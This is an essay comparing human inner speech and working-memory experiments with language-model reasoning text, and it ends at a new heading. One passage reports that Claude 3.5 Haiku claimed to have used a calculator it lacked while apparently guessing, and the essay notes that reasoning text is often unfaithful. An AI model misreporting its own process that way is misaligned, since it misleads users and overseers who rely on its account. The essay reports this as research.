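# Human inner speech, thinking aloud and verbal overshadowing as comparisons for model reasoning text

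## What it means for words to help thinking

Inner speech is silent talking to oneself in a natural language such as English or Japanese. Many people notice it when they plan, rehearse or calculate, and sometimes they say the words aloud. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something that looks similar. They often write out a passage of reasoning before they answer, and on many problems this improves their answers. Words could help thinking in several quite different ways, or accompany it without helping at all, so the similarity doesn't show that they help in both cases or for the same reason.

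A person multiplying 24 by 36 in silence might multiply 24 by 6 to get 144, remember that number while multiplying 24 by 30 to get 720, and add the two to get 864. An observer would hear only the answer. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, the psychologists Ericsson and Simon (1998) recommend this multiplication as practice for people who are about to think aloud, and they list examples of what people say while doing it, such as "carry the 2", "fourteen", "one forty four", "let's see" and "seven twenty". A model might write "24 × 6 = 144. 24 × 30 = 720. 144 + 720 = 864." The model's text would pass for a worked answer in a textbook, whereas nobody would offer the person's fragments as an explanation.

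Inner speech is hard to study because nobody else can hear it. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, define it as the experience of language without audible speech, and warn that this experience varies widely. Fernyhough (2026), in *Inner Speech*, describes a range from full sentences with an accent and a pitch to abbreviated forms with hardly any sound, and thinks it likely that some people have no inner speech at all. Someone who multiplies numbers silently may therefore be doing it with or without words.

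Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people who think aloud voice whatever they are attending to in short-term memory. The experimenter's record of this speech, called a think-aloud protocol, leaves out much of the knowledge and processing behind the answer. Thinking aloud also differs from explaining, which requires a person to spell out each thought for a listener and can change the thinking through that extra work.

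The model's written steps are called reasoning text, or chain of thought. A user can ask for them with a phrase like "let's think step by step", and developers now train many models to produce them unprompted. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning text, the passage as a person reads it, from reasoning tokens, the same sequence regarded as input to the model's later processing. The distinction matters because of how a model produces text.

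### From one token to the next

A token is a unit of text such as a short word, a piece of a longer word, a digit or a punctuation mark. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the length of this list as over 10,000 in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. A layer is one stage of calculation, which updates each token's list using that list and those of earlier tokens. One pass through the model runs the input through all the layers in order and produces a single next token. The number of layers is the same however hard the question is, so one pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another.

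The model then adds the new token to the end of its input and makes another pass. Levy and colleagues write this as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k),$$

where $S_k$ is the sequence after $k$ passes, $M(S_k)$ is the token that the model produces from it, and $\oplus$ means putting one after the other. The starting sequence $S_0$ is the user's question, here "What is 24 × 36?". Once "144" stands in the sequence, every later pass has 144 as part of its input. A calculation too long for one pass can in this way spread over many. Levy and colleagues compare the situation to that of a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds, and who can add one word to the board before each loss.

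Extra tokens add processing in two different ways. A token that the model generates can carry the result of one pass into the next, which lengthens the chain of dependent steps. Any token, even a dot that an experimenter typed, also gives the layers one more list of numbers to work on. The typed dot therefore allows more parallel computation but doesn't lengthen the chain.

### Three accounts, and a doubt about all of them

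On the **content account**, words help because of what they mean. Stating "36 is 30 plus 6" settles how to do the multiplication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) gives an everyday example from the philosopher Keith Frankish. Someone wondering whether to go to a party with colleagues silently asks what it will be like. The question prompts a memory of earlier parties, which prompts the thought that Henry will probably be there, and the person decides to stay at home. Each sentence presents a smaller problem that quick, automatic processes can handle.

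On the more modest **storage account**, words keep an intermediate result available until it is needed, and any code that preserved the result would work as well. People can keep a few words or digits in mind by silently repeating them, using what psychologists call the phonological loop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Wade Munroe about a carried digit in mental arithmetic. If the loop holds only sounds, a person who repeats "six" is storing the sound of the word and has to interpret it as the number six before using it. Munroe concludes that inner speech is essential to such reasoning, even though it stores only a sound.

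On the **computation account**, words help because producing them involves extra processing, whatever the words mean. A model gets more passes through its layers, or more lists of numbers for the layers to update. The parallel with people is less exact. Speaking takes time and attention, and having to explain each step may make a person work in a more orderly way.

*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes the debate about models as one between two hypotheses. Reasoning text may help because it states useful facts, operations and intermediate values, or because additional tokens allow more computation before the answer. The first hypothesis combines content and storage. That is harmless for many purposes, but a comparison with people must separate them, because repeating a digit to remember it helps in a different way from stating a well-chosen plan.

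The words may also merely report a process that would have run without them. The linguist Ray Jackendoff holds a similar view of people. In his view, thought is unconscious and takes place in some other medium, and inner speech is the sound that accompanies it. In some cases, a model's written steps had nothing to do with how it reached its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2025, traced which internal features of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku had influenced its output. When the task required the cosine of 23423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the tracing suggested that it had guessed. When the task required the square root of 0.64, the model did compute the square root of 64, as its written steps indicated, but it may not have needed to write those steps down.

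One account need not fit every case. *Understanding LLM Failures*, a theoretical analysis from 2026, points out that generated tokens can add computing steps and lasting state, but that later computation may ignore them. It recommends changing the text to see whether the answer changes.

### Two senses of "content"

"Content" has two meanings that need to be separated before anyone changes the text. It can mean information specific to the question, so that the words would change if the question changed in a relevant way. It can also mean a meaning that a human reader would recognise. The two coincide in "24 × 6 = 144", which is why people seldom distinguish them.

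Levy and colleagues separate them using the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is calculated from all the earlier ones, so a program that computes them one at a time has to keep a record of them. If the program adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 from every number it reads, the record becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. A reader would think the record was full of mistakes, but the program would work exactly as well as before. In the same way, a model could write 154 where it needed 144. This is a thought experiment about what is possible, and Levy and colleagues leave open whether training on ordinary language pushes models towards using words in their ordinary sense.

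The opposite case, text with a readable meaning but no information specific to the question, is common in everyday prose. "Let me think about this carefully" has a clear meaning but could precede any question. A row of dots has neither readable meaning nor question-specific information. The model's layers can still calculate something about the question at a dot's position, but the result isn't recorded in the dot itself. So when a model does well with text that looks like nonsense, this rules out a need for readable meaning. It rules out a need for question-specific information only if the nonsense was the same for every question.

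In people, the sound of a word can also be held in mind without its meaning. If Munroe is right about the carried digit, the stored sound is specific to the problem, and the person recovers its meaning only by interpreting it.

### What to expect when someone interferes with the words

An experimenter can remove the words, replace them with meaningless ones, introduce errors into them, or require words from someone who would have done the task without them. For each account, the table shows how these changes should affect performance if that account were the whole truth.

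| Account | Words removed | Meaningless words instead | Words corrupted | Words demanded where none would have come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Falls | Falls as far as with removal | Errors in the words turn up in the answer | Improves if the words are apt, falls if they mislead |
| Storage | Falls when a result has to wait for later use | Falls in the same cases, unless the new symbols encode the result | Falls only if the damage hits a result needed later | No gain where nothing has to wait; a fall if speaking gets in the way of the store |
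| Computation | Falls | Keeps most of the benefit | Changes little if the length stays the same | Improves, if the task has a use for more processing |
| Mere report | No change | No change | No change | No change, except perhaps in time taken |

Real results will be less clear-cut than this. A model or a person may notice a planted error and correct it, and the unchanged answer will then look like evidence for mere report. Removing the words may also do less damage than expected because something else replaces them, as when a person pictures the digits. For the last column, studies of people have already found effects in both directions. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when people added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two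 gambles. Neither result fits mere report, and the loss would be expected if speaking disturbed the memory store that held the running total.

Wang and Reid tried to hold a model's reasoning constant and vary only the number of words. They had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired shorter and longer reasoning texts by the same model that followed the same plan. The longer text in each pair had at least one and a half times as many tokens. On a set of mathematics problems, the longer texts of 13 independently trained reasoning models were half a percentage point less accurate, so length made almost no difference. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer texts were about two points more accurate. Plain elaboration made no difference in any family. In the pairs where the longer text did better, the extra text tended to contain checking, such as putting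 the answer back into the problem.

In a second experiment, Wang and Reid had models rewrite reasoning texts in concise and wordy versions with the same steps. The wordy version usually scored one to four points higher. When they masked every number with a placeholder, this advantage grew to a median of 3.24 times its former size on four sets of arithmetic problems. Irrelevant filler of the same length recovered none of it, so neither stored numbers nor length can explain the advantage. Wang and Reid conclude that neither a pure content account nor a pure computation account fits.

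That seems right, but both experiments compare more words with fewer, so a computation account could still hold for the difference between no words and some. Filler tokens, which replace the reasoning text with a fixed sequence such as a row of dots, test that difference more directly. They can help. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports a rise from 54% to about 72% for a DeepSeek model on one addition task, although *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that some kinds of filler ruin another model's multiplication.

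### What philosophers had made of the comparison

Philosophers began comparing language models with inner speech early, though they did not all compare the same things. Mann and Gregory (2024), in *Might text-davinci-003 Have Inner Speech?*, looked for speech hidden inside a model and did not consider written reasoning. They tested text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to the one behind ChatGPT, on tasks that a person would probably do by talking silently. When asked for only the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", the model answered "Bells", whereas a person would run through the line and arrive at "sleigh". It could tell that "dog" and "log" rhyme, but said that "shorten" and "lorten" do not, giving as its reason that the vowel "o" differs from the vowel "o". Mann and Gregory found "at best mixed evidence" of inner speech and were extremely reluctant to attribute any, since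 a very good autocomplete program could have given all the same answers. Even the correct answers are weak evidence, because "Armstrong" is the most likely word to follow a question about the first man on the moon, whether or not the model silently produced "Neil" first.

Buckner (2025), in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, proposes using a whole language model, rather than just its reasoning text, as the inner speech of a larger system. That system would have separate parts for functions such as memory and imagination.

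Chalmers discusses reasoning text directly, calling it "at least analogous" to human thinking out loud because in both cases the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning. Chalmers compares inner speech instead to models that use intermediate steps without showing them as output. Chalmers also cautions that reasoning text is often unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes the model's internal process, and that it probably leaves out a great deal. The text can help despite both faults. For example, the shifted Catalan numbers describe the program's workings poorly, but the program needs them to get the next number.

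## How inner speech holds information in working memory

Working memory holds the small amount of information a person is currently using, such as a phone number they have just read and are about to dial. Psychologists call silent repetition of the number rehearsal. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory whose speech component is the phonological loop. The loop is the most detailed version of the storage account for people, though psychologists still dispute how much of it is right.

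The loop consists of a store and a process that feeds it. The store holds speech sounds for about two seconds before they fade (Hughes, 2024, *The phonological store of working memory*). The process is silent articulation, or pronouncing words without making a noise. Suppose a reader sees the letters B, Q and F on a screen, one after another. The reader silently pronounces B, which puts the sound "bee" into the store, and then does the same with Q. Before "bee" fades, the reader silently repeats "bee, cue", which renews both sounds, and after the third letter repeats "bee, cue, eff". The sounds stay in the store as long as each round takes less time than a sound takes to fade. Someone who hears the letters doesn't need to pronounce them first, because spoken words enter the store directly.

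### As much as a person can say in two seconds

If the model is right, people should remember about as many words as they can say before the first one fades, and so fewer long words than short ones. Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan tested this in *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory* (1975), using lists of five country names. Eight students recalled an average of 4.17 names in the right position when the names were short, such as Chad and Cuba, and 2.80 when they were long, such as Afghanistan and Czechoslovakia. Psychologists call this advantage for short words the word length effect.

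In a later experiment, 14 people saw lists of words with one to five syllables, from "zinc" to "aluminium", and also read the same words aloud as fast as they could. The averages for the five lengths fell close to a straight line,

$$S = 0.17 + 1.87R,$$

where $S$ is the number of words recalled in the right position and $R$ is the number of words read per second. Words that people read at two per second would give a score of about 3.9, and words that they read at one and a half per second would give about 3.0. The slope is a length of time, so memory held roughly what a person could say in a little under two seconds. Fast readers also remembered more than slow readers did.

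Between those two experiments, Baddeley and colleagues had compared words that had the same number of syllables and speech sounds but took different amounts of time to say. People recalled 72% of quick words such as "bishop" and "wicket", and 62% of slow ones such as "harpoon" and "cyclone". This difference seemed to show that speaking time limits recall, but Guitard, Neath and Surprenant (2025) report in *Word length vs. lexical factors* that only the 1975 set of words produces it. Three other sets, whose spoken durations also differed, did not.

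Even the ordinary word length effect may have another cause. Short words such as "cat" have many neighbours (words that differ by one letter, such as "bat" and "cot"), while long words have few. People remember words with many neighbours better, possibly because the neighbours also become active in memory and strengthen the original. When experimenters matched short and long words on 17 properties, including number of neighbours, the advantage of short words disappeared.

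Longer delays don't always cause forgetting either. Oberauer and Lewandowsky, in *Evidence Against Decay in Verbal Working Memory*, had people do a difficult visual search before and after each letter of a six-letter list. Making the delay up to twice as long did not lower recall. People who speak faster tend to remember more, but Mattys, Baddeley and Trenkic (2017), in *Is the superior verbal memory span of Mandarin speakers due to faster rehearsal?*, found that speed did not adequately explain why Mandarin speakers remember more digits than English speakers. As a rule of thumb, people can still be said to hold about as much as they can say in two seconds, but the evidence that sounds are lost from memory after two seconds is weak.

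### What happens when the voice is busy

People make more mistakes when they recall the letters B, G, D in order than when they recall B, Q, F. This phonological similarity effect suggests that people hold the letters in memory as sounds, or as plans for saying them, since similar-sounding names would not otherwise cause more mistakes.

Articulatory suppression can help to tell these apart. An experimenter asks people to repeat something irrelevant, such as "the, the, the", so that they can't say the list silently to themselves. Suppression clearly reduces how much people can hold in memory. In *Assessing the involvement of long-term memory in working memory* (2026), students who kept saying "ba-bi-bou" held 4.00 letters on average, fewer than students who stayed silent in an otherwise identical experiment.

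With written lists, suppression abolishes the effects of both similar sounds and word length. B, G, D becomes no harder to recall than B, Q, F. Baddeley and colleagues found that five-syllable words became no harder than one-syllable words when people repeatedly counted from one to eight as they read. The loop model explains this because, if written words never turn into sounds, the length and similarity of those sounds can't matter. With heard lists, both effects survive suppression, although people remember less overall. Heard words reach the store without articulation, so similar sounds can still get mixed up there.

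The survival of the word length effect is harder to explain. If long words are harder to remember because they take longer to rehearse, blocking rehearsal should remove the effect whether people read the words or heard them. Baddeley and colleagues suggested that suppression stops people from turning print into sound but leaves rehearsal intact. Their participants also stopped counting as soon as the list ended, so they could have rehearsed while recalling it.

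Baddeley and Hitch first tried to explain verbal working memory with articulation alone. *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop* remarks that constantly converting between a sound code and a speech code looks like "a pointless game of representational ping-pong". But they needed a separate store, mainly because the similarity effect persisted under suppression when people heard the list.

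Articulatory suppression does not block inner sound completely. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2017), in *Phonological recoding under articulatory suppression*, found that people under suppression could still spot rhymes among written words well above chance, but they more often accepted pairs that only look as if they rhyme, such as "give" and "five".

### Carrying the 1 in 58 + 67

Someone who adds 58 and 67 in their head by the usual school method starts with the units. Adding 8 and 7 gives 15, so the answer ends in 5 and a 1 carries over to the tens. Adding 5 and 6 gives 11, and the carried 1 makes it 12, so the answer is 125. The person has to remember the carried 1 while adding 5 and 6. They have to remember the final 5 for longer, because it comes at the end of "one hundred and twenty-five". If they heard the problem instead of reading it, they also have to remember the tens digits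 while adding the units.

Now suppose the person has to say "the, the, the" throughout. They should still have little difficulty knowing that 8 plus 7 is 15, since most adults have memorized that fact. The trouble would come during the wait, when they could forget the carried 1 and answer 115, or forget the 5 and know only that the answer is a hundred and twenty-something. If the problem is on paper, the person can look back at 58 and 67, but they have to remember the carried 1 and the final 5.

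The evidence from real arithmetic is less clear. *Categorical and continuous* reports that sums with a carry take longer and produce more mistakes, but these sums also involve an extra addition, so memory may not be the reason. People silently rehearse interim totals when they add a long series of numbers, according to *Interactivity mitigates the impact of working memory depletion on mental arithmetic performance*, and giving the phonological loop something else to hold interferes with arithmetic that requires counting. *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition*, however, describes the findings about which parts of working memory arithmetic uses as "quite mixed".

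Differences in method may be part of the explanation. Someone who starts with 50 plus 60 has no carried digit to remember, but has to hold 110 while adding 8 and 7. Remembering a carried digit doesn't strictly require speech. The carry is always 0 or 1 when adding two numbers, so a bent finger or a small 1 on paper could store it as well as the word "one".

### Is there a separate store?

The psychologist Dylan Jones and colleagues argue that the store doesn't exist. On their view, which Hughes defends, people remember a list with the abilities they otherwise use to plan and hear speech. A list such as B, D, P is hard because it is a tongue-twister. Speakers sometimes accidentally swap sounds, as in "overinstated flate" for "overinflated state", and they do this more easily when the sounds that follow are alike. "Bee" and "dee" have the same vowel, so someone who plans to say B, D may end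 up with D, B. Suppression stops a person from forming the speech plan, so they can't make this error.

This explains the results for written lists but not for heard ones. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven-letter lists and found that, under suppression, the similarity effect survived mainly in the last few letters. People remember the end of a heard list especially well, and Jones and colleagues attributed this to ordinary hearing, which tracks the order of sounds better when they differ. Adding one more spoken item, which people could ignore, removed the similarity effect. The effect returned when other sounds made the extra item seem separate from the list.

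Baddeley acknowledged the challenge and replied that seven letters plus suppression had overloaded the store, so people stopped using it, and that with six letters the effect did appear throughout the list. Jones and colleagues then tried five-item lists and also found the effect throughout, but it disappeared when they added an extra spoken item at each end. It returned when a different voice spoke the extra items, although people remembered about as much overall in both experiments.

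That last pair of results is the best evidence against the store. The extra items had the same speech sounds in either voice, so changing the voice shouldn't affect a store that holds only speech sounds. Overload is an unlikely explanation because overall performance was the same. However, Longoni, Richardson and Aiello (1993), in *Articulatory rehearsal and phonological storage in working memory*, found that the similarity effect for heard lists survived suppression even with ten seconds between the list and recall. They took this to support a separate store. But the stored sounds are supposed to fade in two seconds, well before recall. Hughes makes the same objection to the six-letter experiment, which also had a ten-second delay.

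Whether people keep the sounds in a special store or in a speech plan matters less for the storage account than for the loop model, because the items are still available later either way.

### Does repeating a list help anyone remember it?

The storage account would face a more serious problem if rehearsal did not preserve anything. People who rehearse more do tend to remember more, but this could be because remembering more lets them rehearse more, since nobody can repeat a word they have forgotten.

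Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2015), in *Rehearsal in serial recall*, built rehearsal into a computer model of fading memory and found that it helped very little. A person who rehearses words in the wrong order strengthens that order. Early words also get the most repetitions, and can become so strong that they come to mind in place of later ones.

In *Does articulatory rehearsal help immediate serial recall?*, Souza and Oberauer (2018) tested whether rehearsing a list helps people recall it in order. Students saw six German words, one every five seconds, and did any rehearsing aloud. When they had to repeat the whole list so far after each new word, they said about 31 words per list, compared with 22 when they could rehearse as they liked. Their recall was no better, and in a later experiment it was worse.

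In the final experiment, students read aloud from the screen in the gaps between list words. In one condition they read "babibu" repeatedly, and in the other they read list words in the order an earlier participant had chosen when rehearsing freely. They recalled about the same number of words in the correct position in both conditions. Rehearsal did help them remember which words had been on the list, regardless of order. They remembered 77% of concrete words with rehearsal and 66% with "babibu", and 58% and 45% of abstract words. Souza and Oberauer think that suppression, such as repeating "babibu", usually harms memory because the irrelevant speech interferes with the list, so this harm doesn't prove that rehearsal helps.

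Their follow-up, *No Evidence That Articulatory Rehearsal Improves Complex Span Performance* (2020), gave one group practice in rehearsing the whole list, then had them rehearse while making spatial judgements between the words. The number of words they rehearsed per list rose from about 22 to 37, but they remembered no more than before. A group without the practice improved slightly.

One objection is that six words, many of them long, are more than the loop can hold. Souza and Oberauer replied that people can perfectly recall any list short enough to rehearse without error anyway, so rehearsing it is pointless. *The maxispan procedure makes the phonological similarity effect disappear* (2024) undermines that reply. In this procedure, people rehearse only a few letters of a longer list and hold the others by attention alone. They recalled the rehearsed letters almost perfectly and also did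 better on the unrehearsed ones, presumably because they had more attention to spare. The benefit shrank when they had to rehearse more letters.

Rehearsal can help adults, at least when they use it for a few items, but making them rehearse a long list doesn't help. Children may be different, since Oberauer (2019), in *Is Rehearsal an Effective Maintenance Strategy for Working Memory?*, reports that experiments on rehearsal had improved children's working memory but not adults'.

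To add 58 and 67, a person has to hold only two new digits, the 1 and the 5 from 8 + 7 = 15. That is well within anyone's capacity, but the person also has to remember which digit to carry. Someone who carries the 5 and keeps the 1 as the last digit gets 161 instead of 125. If Souza and Oberauer are right that repetition preserves items better than their order, repeating "one, five" would do little to prevent this mistake.

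### The right digit, held as a sound

The stored digit has to be correct, because a person who carries 2 instead of 1 gets 135. As in Munroe's example, the person only has to hold the sound of "one" during the wait, or the plan for saying it, and not its meaning. The similarity effect supports this, because people mix up items that sound alike. Someone holding the final 5 might recall it as "nine", which has the same vowel as "five", and answer 129.

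Evidence from rehearsal gives little support to the computation account. In the "babibu" experiment, people spoke in every gap in both conditions, but they remembered more of the words when they repeated them than when they said "babibu". Extra time helped even when people filled it with "babibu", but only with concrete words, which suggests that they were picturing what the words stood for. If so, the useful extra processing happened alongside the speech and did not depend on it.

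Experiments on remembering lists leave the content account largely untested. "Carry the 1" names a digit and includes an instruction for using it. A list of unrelated words includes no such instruction, so these experiments can show how people keep the 1 in mind, but not whether telling themselves to carry it makes the sum easier.

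## What people can still do when inner speech is blocked or missing

People also talk to themselves about what to do next, as when a cook silently says "now the eggs". To test whether this helps, psychologists run dual-task experiments, which combine a main task with articulatory suppression. If inner speech was helping, performance on the main task should fall.

Performance could also fall because repeating "a, b, c" is distracting in itself, since the person has to hold a rhythm and remember to continue. Experimenters therefore also test people while they tap a foot, which takes some attention but leaves the voice free. Only the extra fall in performance during speaking, compared with tapping, is evidence about inner speech.

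Even then, speaking may simply be more tiring than tapping. A better experiment uses two versions of the main task that differ in how much work they leave for inner speech. In one version people might add 3 to every number on a list, and in the other they might alternate between adding 3 and subtracting 3. The sums are equally easy, but only the alternating list requires people to remember which operation comes next. The harm that blocking inner speech does to this remembering is

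$$(A_s - R_s) - (A_t - R_t),$$

where $A$ is the time for an alternating list, $R$ is the time for a list that repeats one operation, and the subscripts stand for speaking and tapping. Suppose that, while tapping, people need 60 seconds for a repeated list and 72 for an alternating one, and that while speaking they need 66 and 92. Alternating costs 12 seconds with tapping and 26 with speaking. The remaining 14 seconds are hard to explain as general distraction, since distraction should have slowed the repeated list too.

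### Plus, minus, plus

Emerson and Miyake (2003), in *The role of inner speech in task switching*, ran this kind of experiment with sums on paper. On some lists people kept to one operation, and on others they alternated between adding and subtracting. On an alternating list with 3 as the number to add or subtract, 45, 83, 22 and 55 would become 48, 80, 25 and 52. While doing the sums, people either repeated "a-b-c" in time with a beat every 750 milliseconds or tapped a foot. The switch cost, which is the extra time that alternating takes, rose sharply when they had to say "a-b-c".

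Three further experiments tested what makes this effect larger or smaller. Making the tasks harder did not change it, and neither did adding more tasks to switch between. This counts against the idea that speaking merely uses up attention, because it should then have disrupted harder tasks more. The only thing that mattered was whether the page showed which operation came next. Saying "a-b-c" did less damage when there were cues beside the numbers, and plus and minus signs helped more than colours, which people still had to translate into operations. Emerson and Miyake concluded that people use inner speech to cue themselves, by bringing to mind the sound of the next task's name.

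Later experiments support this. In *Effect of articulatory suppression on task-switching performance* (2004), people under suppression had higher switch costs than people who tapped or did nothing extra, but only when there were no cues. In *Inner speech as a retrieval aid for task goals* (2004), Miyake, Emerson and colleagues had people judge either the colour or the shape of an object, with a cue each time showing which. Suppression increased the switch cost when the cue was only the letter C or S, but made no difference when it was the whole word COLOR or SHAPE.

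Blocking inner speech did harm even though the letters were there every time and nobody had to remember which task came next. A pure storage account would predict little harm. Presumably people were turning C into "colour" and using the word to prepare for the judgement. This is closer to the content account, on which words help through what they mean. People might instead have been rehearsing what the letters stood for, though C for colour hardly needs rehearsal.

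### Keeping one's place

An alternating list requires people both to keep their place in the pattern and to switch from one operation to the other. Experimenters can separate these demands with the pattern add, add, subtract, subtract. The second "add" requires no switch, but people still need to know that it is the second one.

Saeki and Saito (2004) used this pattern with decisions about letters and numbers. Suppression made people slower and less accurate than tapping did, both when the task changed and when it stayed the same. This suggests that inner speech mainly helps people keep track of their place in the pattern. If it helped only with switching tasks, suppression should not have hurt performance when the task stayed the same.

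Laurent, Millot and colleagues (2016), in *Inner Speech sustains Predictable Task Switching*, tried to measure inner speech without blocking it. They placed electrodes over the throat muscles of 32 students, since these muscles can be slightly active even when people talk silently. Alternating between adding and subtracting 3 increased muscle activity whether or not plus and minus signs cued the operation, but the increase was about twice as large without the signs.

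In a second experiment, 23 students followed the add, add, subtract, subtract pattern. Throat muscle activity for each answer averaged 10.0 units when the whole list used one operation, 11.6 when an operation repeated within a mixed list, and 11.9 when it changed. Laurent and colleagues took this to show that people use speech more for keeping track of the pattern than for switching. But their measure adds up all the activity until the person answers, and the answers took an average of 2.17, 2.50 and 2.66 seconds respectively. Activity per second was almost the same in all three cases, so the totals may have risen only because the students took longer to answer. The cues also made no difference in this experiment, so the throat recordings are weaker evidence than the suppression results.

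In an undergraduate thesis at the University of California, San Diego, Wynn asked 36 students how they had alternated between adding and subtracting 1. Some said they talked themselves through it, and one had kept saying "add" and "minus" in their head. When the students did the task while reciting the months or the days of the week, 14 switched from a verbal strategy to a different one. Some looked back at their previous answer to see whether they had just added or subtracted, and others said they were "just winging it". The thesis had no tapping condition, so it can't show how much of the slowing came from losing inner speech, but it does show that people can find substitutes within minutes. So even when suppression does little harm, inner speech may still have been useful to people who were free to use it.

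### From sums to puzzles

Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan (2023), in *Verbal interference paradigms*, reviewed 101 papers that used verbal interference, meaning any secondary task intended to occupy language. They included only papers with a control task. Taken together, the 16 studies of task switching support the idea that people cue themselves with words. From nine studies of mental arithmetic, they concluded that inner speech probably serves as a workspace, which fits the need to remember the carried 1 when adding 58 and 67.

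Reciting a familiar sequence seldom disrupted verbal reasoning, even though the problems consist of sentences, but generating random numbers did disrupt it. A typical problem might state that all bakers are cyclists and that no cyclists are swimmers, and ask whether a baker can be a swimmer.

Counting "one, two, three" and producing random numbers both keep the voice busy, but counting is almost automatic, while producing random numbers requires people to remember the last few and avoid patterns such as "four, five, six". The harm therefore probably comes from the planning and monitoring. People can evidently work out how bakers relate to swimmers while their voice is occupied, though they still need language to understand the premises.

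In non-verbal reasoning, such as choosing the shape that completes a pattern, only 2 of 12 studies found an impairment specific to verbal interference. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so the other ten don't prove that there is none. Still, studies using the same method regularly find effects on task switching. If inner speech were as important for visual puzzles as it is for keeping track of which task comes next without a cue, more than two studies should have found an impairment.

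### A room with one blue wall

One experiment seemed to show that people need language to combine two kinds of information. In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) hid an object in a corner of a small rectangular room while a person watched. The person then turned around with eyes closed until they were disoriented, and searched for the object.

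The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. If the object was where a long wall meets a short wall on its right, the diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement of walls. One wall was blue, and adults normally used the colour to choose the correct corner. When they had to repeat a recorded passage of speech as they heard it, they searched the two corners about equally often, as rats and young children had done in earlier experiments. Adults who clapped along to a rhythm instead could still use the blue wall. A natural explanation was that people need a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" to combine the colour with the shape of the room.

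Later experimenters often failed to reproduce this result. Ratliff and Newcombe (2008), in *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?*, reproduced it when people did not know the task in advance, but not when they had explicit instructions. A spatial secondary task interfered with using the wall at least as much as repeating speech did. In a larger room, neither task interfered. People can therefore combine colour and shape while repeating speech. Participants in the original experiment may have overlooked the wall because they had little attention to spare and no reason to think it mattered.

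### People who report little inner speech

A person who has always had little inner speech has had years to find other ways of doing things, unlike someone who has to repeat "a-b-c" for a minute. In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) compared 46 people who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Both groups, chosen from 1,037 people who answered a questionnaire with questions such as whether they think problems over by silently talking to themselves, did four tasks.

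In the memory task, people saw five words one at a time and typed them in order. The group with more inner speech put an average of 4.19 unrelated words in the right position, compared with 3.69 for the group with less. In the rhyme task, people saw two pictures, such as a bone and a cone, and decided whether the names rhymed. When the names rhymed and had similar spellings, the group with more inner speech was right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the other group. The groups did not differ reliably in speed.

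In task switching, by contrast, the differences between the groups were not statistically reliable. People added or subtracted 3, much as in Emerson and Miyake's experiments. When they had to alternate without cues, accuracy was 94.6% in the group with more inner speech and 93.2% in the group with less, and the groups' average times were within about 30 milliseconds of each other. In the last task, people judged whether two animal silhouettes were identical. People are slower to notice that two pictures differ when both show dogs than when one shows a dog and the other a cat, possibly because both dogs bring the same word to mind. The delay was about 80 milliseconds overall, and it did not depend on how much inner speech people reported.

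Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with little inner speech keep track of tasks in other, equally good ways. This is compatible with the suppression experiments, because if most people say "plus, minus" to themselves, preventing this will disrupt them, even if someone who had never done it would do just as well using another method. However, the study was large enough to detect only medium or large differences between the groups, so the group with less inner speech may have had a small, undetected disadvantage in switching.

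Some participants said that they talked aloud during the memory task or the rhyme task. Among them, the gap between the groups disappeared, which suggests that speech helped whether it was silent or aloud. But only 13 people in the group with less inner speech talked aloud to remember the words. They also chose to do so, so they may have differed from the others in some other way.

### Is anyone's mind silent?

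Nedergaard and Lupyan proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech. In the commentary *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, Lind (2025) accepts their results as an original contribution but finds no compelling evidence that anyone lacks inner speech altogether. Nedergaard and Lupyan had acknowledged that many people in their group with less inner speech reported having some. Their experiment therefore compares people who have less inner speech with people who have more, and can't establish what happens when someone has none.

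Nedergaard and Lupyan expected people with little inner speech to show a weaker phonological similarity effect, meaning that similar-sounding words such as "bought", "caught" and "taut" would hinder their memory less. These people recalled 0.67 fewer of the similar words than of the unrelated ones, and the group with more inner speech recalled 0.76 fewer, but the difference between the groups was not reliable. People who seldom notice an inner voice may still be using the sounds of words to remember a list.

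In a method called descriptive experience sampling, a signal interrupts people at random moments during the day, and they describe what was in their mind just before it. About 22% of the time, they report a definite thought without words or images. One woman was wondering whether a friend would arrive in a car or a pickup truck, but experienced no words and no picture of either vehicle. Such reports suggest that people can be conscious of a specific question without hearing it in words, even if they hear words often at other times.

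Both sides of the dispute cite findings from this method. A second commentary, *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*, argues that anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct. Researchers can validate a construct such as intelligence by checking whether scores predict performance on other tasks, but a description of an experience mainly needs to be faithful to it. On this view, a poor score on a rhyme task can't settle whether a person's mind is silent. However, performance is what matters for deciding whether words help thinking, and the silence could be genuine even if speech-like processing continues unnoticed.

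### When language itself is damaged

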